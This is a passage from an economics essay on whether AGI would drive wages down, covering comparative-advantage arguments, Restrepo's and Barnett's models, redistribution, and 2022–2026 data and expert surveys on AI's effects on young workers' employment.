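In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of reinstatement with Daron Acemoglu, asks where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power and that the supply of it keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy, logistics and science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality and the arts, is supplementary.

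Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because people do it cheaply enough that compute has better uses. In both cases nobody will pay a worker more than the compute that could do the same job would cost:

*highest possible wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the work*

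Wages stay above zero but no longer rise with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers about 10^21, with a possible long-run total of 10^54. Ten billion brains would perform at most 10^28, a negligible fraction of that long-run total. Today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so if machines needed as much computation as a brain to do human work, there would be far too little computing capacity to replace the workforce now.

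Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. A representative group of them could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay them at least that much. But he compares their wages with those in an economy that uses no compute for work, so total wages can still rise during the transition and then fall, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and the owners of AI would be bidding for the same resources. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if workers and AI compete for them, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of both.

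### The argument over comparative advantage

In the best-known case for optimism, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people would have a comparative advantage in something even if AI became better than them at everything, because they would give up less other output to do it than AI would. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Using AI involves a similar tradeoff, since compute is limited and using it for one task leaves less for others.

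In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value when used for an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it should be used there, and the doctor should see the patient. Smith adds that more compute does not change this, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for compute.

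But the gap between $1,000 and $2,000 is unlikely to last. Owners will keep moving compute into engineering until an extra unit earns no more there than in medicine, and AI will then do both jobs. Restrepo makes the equivalent point about trade between a very large country and a small one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs set the price.

A simple example shows what this means for pay. Suppose that in an hour an AI or a person can make either of two goods, X or Y, in these amounts:

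| | X per hour | Y per hour | Cost of making 1 Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 X |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 X |

If a person can make 1 X or 1 Y an hour, and an AI is better at both but could make 10 X in the time it takes to make 1 Y, the person has a comparative advantage in Y. If the AI still makes some of each good, 1 Y trades for 10 X. The person therefore makes Y and earns 10 X an hour, ten times as much as by making X. The person's pay doubles to 20 X an hour if the AI becomes twice as good at making X, but halves to 5 X if the AI instead becomes twice as good at making Y.

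Suppose a job pays 10 X an hour and a day's food costs 2 X, so an hour's pay buys five days' food. If AI's demand for land and energy raises the price of a day's food to 20 X, the worker keeps the same job and wage and can still earn a day's food in two hours. But an eight-hour day brings in only 80 X, so a full-time worker could no longer live on wages if a day's food cost more than that.

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but they were still replaced because their work became worth less than the feed, land and care they needed.

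Matthew Barnett makes the general argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Wages in a competitive market equal what one more worker adds to output. AGI would hugely increase the number of workers, which would lower wages unless capital or technology kept up. Investors can add capital, but railways and factories grow more slowly than the stock of computers. Better technology could keep wages high for many years, but it cannot improve forever, since growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy limit output. In a human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence because starvation reduces the number of workers. AI workers that need fewer resources than people would remove that floor.

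Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stresses that even then, people could live well on other income.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who had also argued that AGI would not make labour worthless, replied to Barnett in *What About The Horses?* (2025). Barnett's model treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, which would require AI to have the same advantage over them in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to being a perfect substitute for horses. But AI is much further ahead of people in some tasks than in others, so more AI should raise what each person can produce. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, as farmers use tractors. Tabarrok admits that wages could still fall if the prices of the goods people make fell faster than people's productivity rose.

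He is right that imperfect substitution helps workers, but it does not guarantee that they can afford to live. The AI in the example above is an imperfect substitute because it is 100 times as good as a person at X but only ten times as good at Y. The worker gains from trade but can still go hungry if food becomes too expensive.

Smith agrees about this danger. When he reposted his essay on Noahpinion two years later, he explained that he had said good jobs were possible, not certain, and that the real threat was AI taking the land and energy people need. He favours legal limits on data centres to prevent this. He and Barnett therefore disagree more about how soon resources will run short and whether governments will act than about comparative advantage.

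The evidence on timing supports Smith. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has not clearly risen, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. A general shortage of resources within 20 years therefore looks unlikely, but Barnett's short-run argument requires only a shortage of factories and other equipment.

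### Human service, protected jobs and ownership

People may prefer to get some services from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason why human labour will not disappear soon, and cite sport, theatre, teaching and therapy. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough gap in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His example is persuasive for medicine but much less so for football, where customers pay to watch people play.

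The law can reserve work too. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can continue to grow even when machines could do everything. But nothing in economics ensures that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Reserving more jobs by law would also mean giving up a growing share of what machines could produce.

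Income from ownership could replace wages altogether. People who own shares in AI companies would gain as labour's share of income fell, but wealth is very unequally distributed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. They suggest Alaska as a model for sharing wealth. The state invests part of its oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

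Fast growth would make such sharing cheaper. If the labour share halved, output would have to double to restore workers' total pay, which takes about 7 years at 10 per cent growth and 35 years at 2 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) concludes that compensating workers would be a surprisingly modest problem if AI brought growth of 5 to 15 per cent a year, but very difficult if growth stayed ordinary. Even if a country could afford the compensation, voters or legislators would still have to approve it.

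### Political influence without work

Some writers on AI safety doubt that voters would keep the power to do so. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work, strikes would threaten nobody and states could raise their revenue from AI companies, so leaders would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if no AI ever rebelled. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's point about voting counts against this. Voters set minimum wages, and Alaskans approved their fund by two to one. Pensioners, most of whom no longer work, are also a powerful group in many democracies. But they have that power in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet had to function without needing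 most of its citizens' labour, so these examples are weaker evidence than they seem that voters would keep their power.

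## What do the data and the experts say so far?

The models of full automation describe an economy that does not exist yet, but economists have four years of data on how more limited AI affects jobs, starting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI has had little visible effect on total American employment. Young people entering the occupations where AI is most useful have had a harder time, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

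### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The study follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up, and divides them into five groups.

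Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

By the same measure, the shortfall has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 per cent, but those estimates were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19 per cent figure.

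Firms have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. This is roughly what we would expect from the displacement and productivity effects. Advertisements for software jobs also fit this pattern. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that they rose by 15 per cent after the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and that senior posts made up 71 per cent of the increase.

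Base pay has hardly changed in the payroll data, but new graduates may still earn less if they have to take different jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries.

### Is AI the cause?

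Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. Either could explain a fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

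Other checks are less favourable. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement* that they cannot yet determine how much of the gap AI caused.

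Danish data provide the strongest reason to doubt that AI is responsible. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but that it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were responsible, the firms that use it should have cut back most. The test is not decisive, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI may still stop hiring juniors in anticipation of it, or lose business to a rival that uses it. AI probably explains part of the American gap, but no study has established how much.

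### Why calm totals settle little

Brynjolfsson, who predicted disruption in his books of the 2010s, said in August 2026 that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

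The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for disruption in another way, by measuring how fast the mix of occupations changes. It uses a dissimilarity index, which adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

*index = ½ × sum of |share now − share at the start|*

If 5 per cent of all workers move from clerical work to nursing, for example, the clerical share falls by 5 points, the nursing share rises by 5, and the index is 5 per cent. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT than in the early years of computers and the internet, but that the change had sped up before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed steady, and exposed occupations did not become more common among the unemployed. In June 2026 the Budget Lab still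 found no connection between AI use and changes in employment.

The index would not detect firms replacing junior programmers with senior ones, for example, because the number of programmers would stay the same. The researchers say that their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a severe one.

The latest US job figures are weak but do not clearly show that AI is the cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4 per cent and average growth of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that growth had averaged 47,000 over the last three months, which by most estimates is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration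 is close to zero. This is consistent with the automation commission's 1966 arithmetic, in which an economy needs few new jobs if its labour force hardly grows.

These totals are consistent with a false alarm, but also with the early stage of a real one. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise before they collapse, so good wages today are weak evidence about later ones. The group in difficulty is also small. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6 per cent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that lasting effects of the current models would probably take years to appear in the data. The stable totals do count against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

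Other figures would be more informative than total employment. If output per person grew unusually fast while real wages stagnated and profits rose, workers' share of income would be falling, as the displacement effect predicts. As of July 2026, Platformer reported that AI had produced no measurable productivity gains, which makes it harder to blame AI for large job losses. Losses across many industries would also be more worrying than losses in one. In November 2026, employment changed little in every major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

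The next recession will be a better test of fears of AI job loss than any month of growth. The best answer to the alarm about automation in the 1960s was that unemployment fell once spending recovered. Economists could not give that answer again if spending recovered after a future recession but employment did not.

### What economists expect

Economists sound much less sure about AI than about earlier automation, but part of the apparent change comes from differences in the poll questions. In a 2014 poll by the University of Chicago's IGM panel, 34 of 45 leading economists agreed or strongly agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States, and only one disagreed (Kent Clark Center, *Robots*). They were more divided over whether information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages. Fifteen agreed, nine disagreed, and most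 of the rest were uncertain.

In May 2026 the same forum, now called the Clark Center, asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. With votes weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). More than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers.

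An economist could consistently agree with the 2014 statement and be uncertain about the 2026 one, because the first was about the past and the second was about the future. The 2026 question also covered only unemployment, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth commented to the Kent Clark Center that technologies that displace labour have historically lowered labour force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard thought AI was also more likely to lower participation than to raise unemployment. Many of the men who lost factory jobs after the 1960s left the labour force.

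In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on the number of jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, Platformer reports.

### Forecasts for a world of rapid progress

In the most detailed survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and his co-authors (including Philip Trammell) questioned economists, AI experts from companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants took eight hours on average. They gave numerical forecasts for the American economy, first in general and then under three scenarios of what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030.

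In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters put the probability of the rapid scenario at 12.6 per cent, and the public put it at 18.1 per cent.

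The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. The labour force participation rate was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

| Group | People in sample | Participation, general forecast | Participation, rapid AI progress | Yearly growth, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 60% | 54% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
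| General public | 401 | 60% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

Much of the expected fall in participation is due to an ageing population rather than AI. Economists expected participation of 59.2 per cent even with slow AI progress, so faster AI accounts for 4.2 points of the fall to 55 per cent. The survey's summary describes that difference as roughly half the decline, or about 10 million jobs.

That would be a large loss but far from the end of work. The economists expected modest growth despite capable AI mainly because electricity, cars and computers had taken decades to affect productivity, so they were relying partly on the historical record. They were also much less certain than the medians suggest. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario gave about a 14 per cent chance that participation would fall below 45 per cent by 2050.

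The general forecast may already need revision. Economists expected labour force participation to fall to 61.0 per cent by the start of 2030. By November 2026 it was 61.8 per cent, so half of the expected fall had happened in less than two years. However, low immigration and ageing may account for the decline, and one month's figure does not establish a trend.

The survey also found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast it will improve. For example, Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both expect AI to advance quickly, but the Carnegie Endowment places Andreessen among "the excited" and Amodei among "the alarmed" because they disagree about whether new jobs will appear fast enough. If the finding is right, better AI will not settle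 the debate by itself. However, the survey's scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for 2030. Two economists who accept the same scenario may still expect very different AI by 2050, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

Sample size is another weakness. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. They reweighted the economists' answers because younger and European economists were more likely to take part, but weights cannot correct for differences in opinion between experts who agreed to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who did not.

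### How near is full automation?

AI can now do programming, writing, research and reasoning that seemed out of reach a few years ago, but it cannot do every human task, and robots cannot yet work in just any home or factory. Even the survey's rapid scenario covers most tasks, not all. In an earlier survey that Karger and his co-authors cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task. They answered before much of the recent progress, so many would probably give an earlier date today.

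What AI can do also differs from what firms use it for. The Budget Lab's researchers found little correlation between the jobs where AI could be useful and those where people used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They note that AI can outperform radiologists, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. But automation made up 77 per cent of the tasks for which businesses built Claude into their own software, compared with about half of ordinary chatbot use.

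### Company leaders, the public and governments

The most alarming forecasts have come from people who sell AI. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* cites Amodei's prediction of May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent in that time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while wealth grew enormously. Both have a commercial interest in such claims, since a product that can replace employees is worth more to customers and investors. But such warnings also invite regulation and public hostility, so self-interest doesn't fully explain them. Amodei's five years run until 2030. Unemployment is far below his range, and junior hiring would have to decline much faster for him to be right about entry-level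 jobs.

Most Americans are worried, though more about other people's jobs than their own. In a 2025 Gallup survey nearly three-quarters expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while nearly one in five workers told pollsters that AI or automation was likely to replace them, according to *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse*. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than 70 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Yet when Karger and his co-authors asked for numerical forecasts, the public predicted a smaller fall in labour-force participation than economists did. The public also supported a job guarantee, which only 13.7 per cent of economists favoured.

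Official forecasts still show job growth, but some governments have become more cautious. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects more than five million additional jobs between 2024 and 2034, growth of about 3 per cent. China has encouraged companies to adopt AI while discouraging layoffs, and in July 2026 it declined, for the first time since the 1990s, to set a five-year target for new urban jobs.

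The same month, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and that the risks include "large-scale job displacement". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories. One is Daron Acemoglu, even though he expects AI to take over relatively little work. He could sign because the statement describes only what AI "may" and "could" do. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare, but proposes no specific policy.
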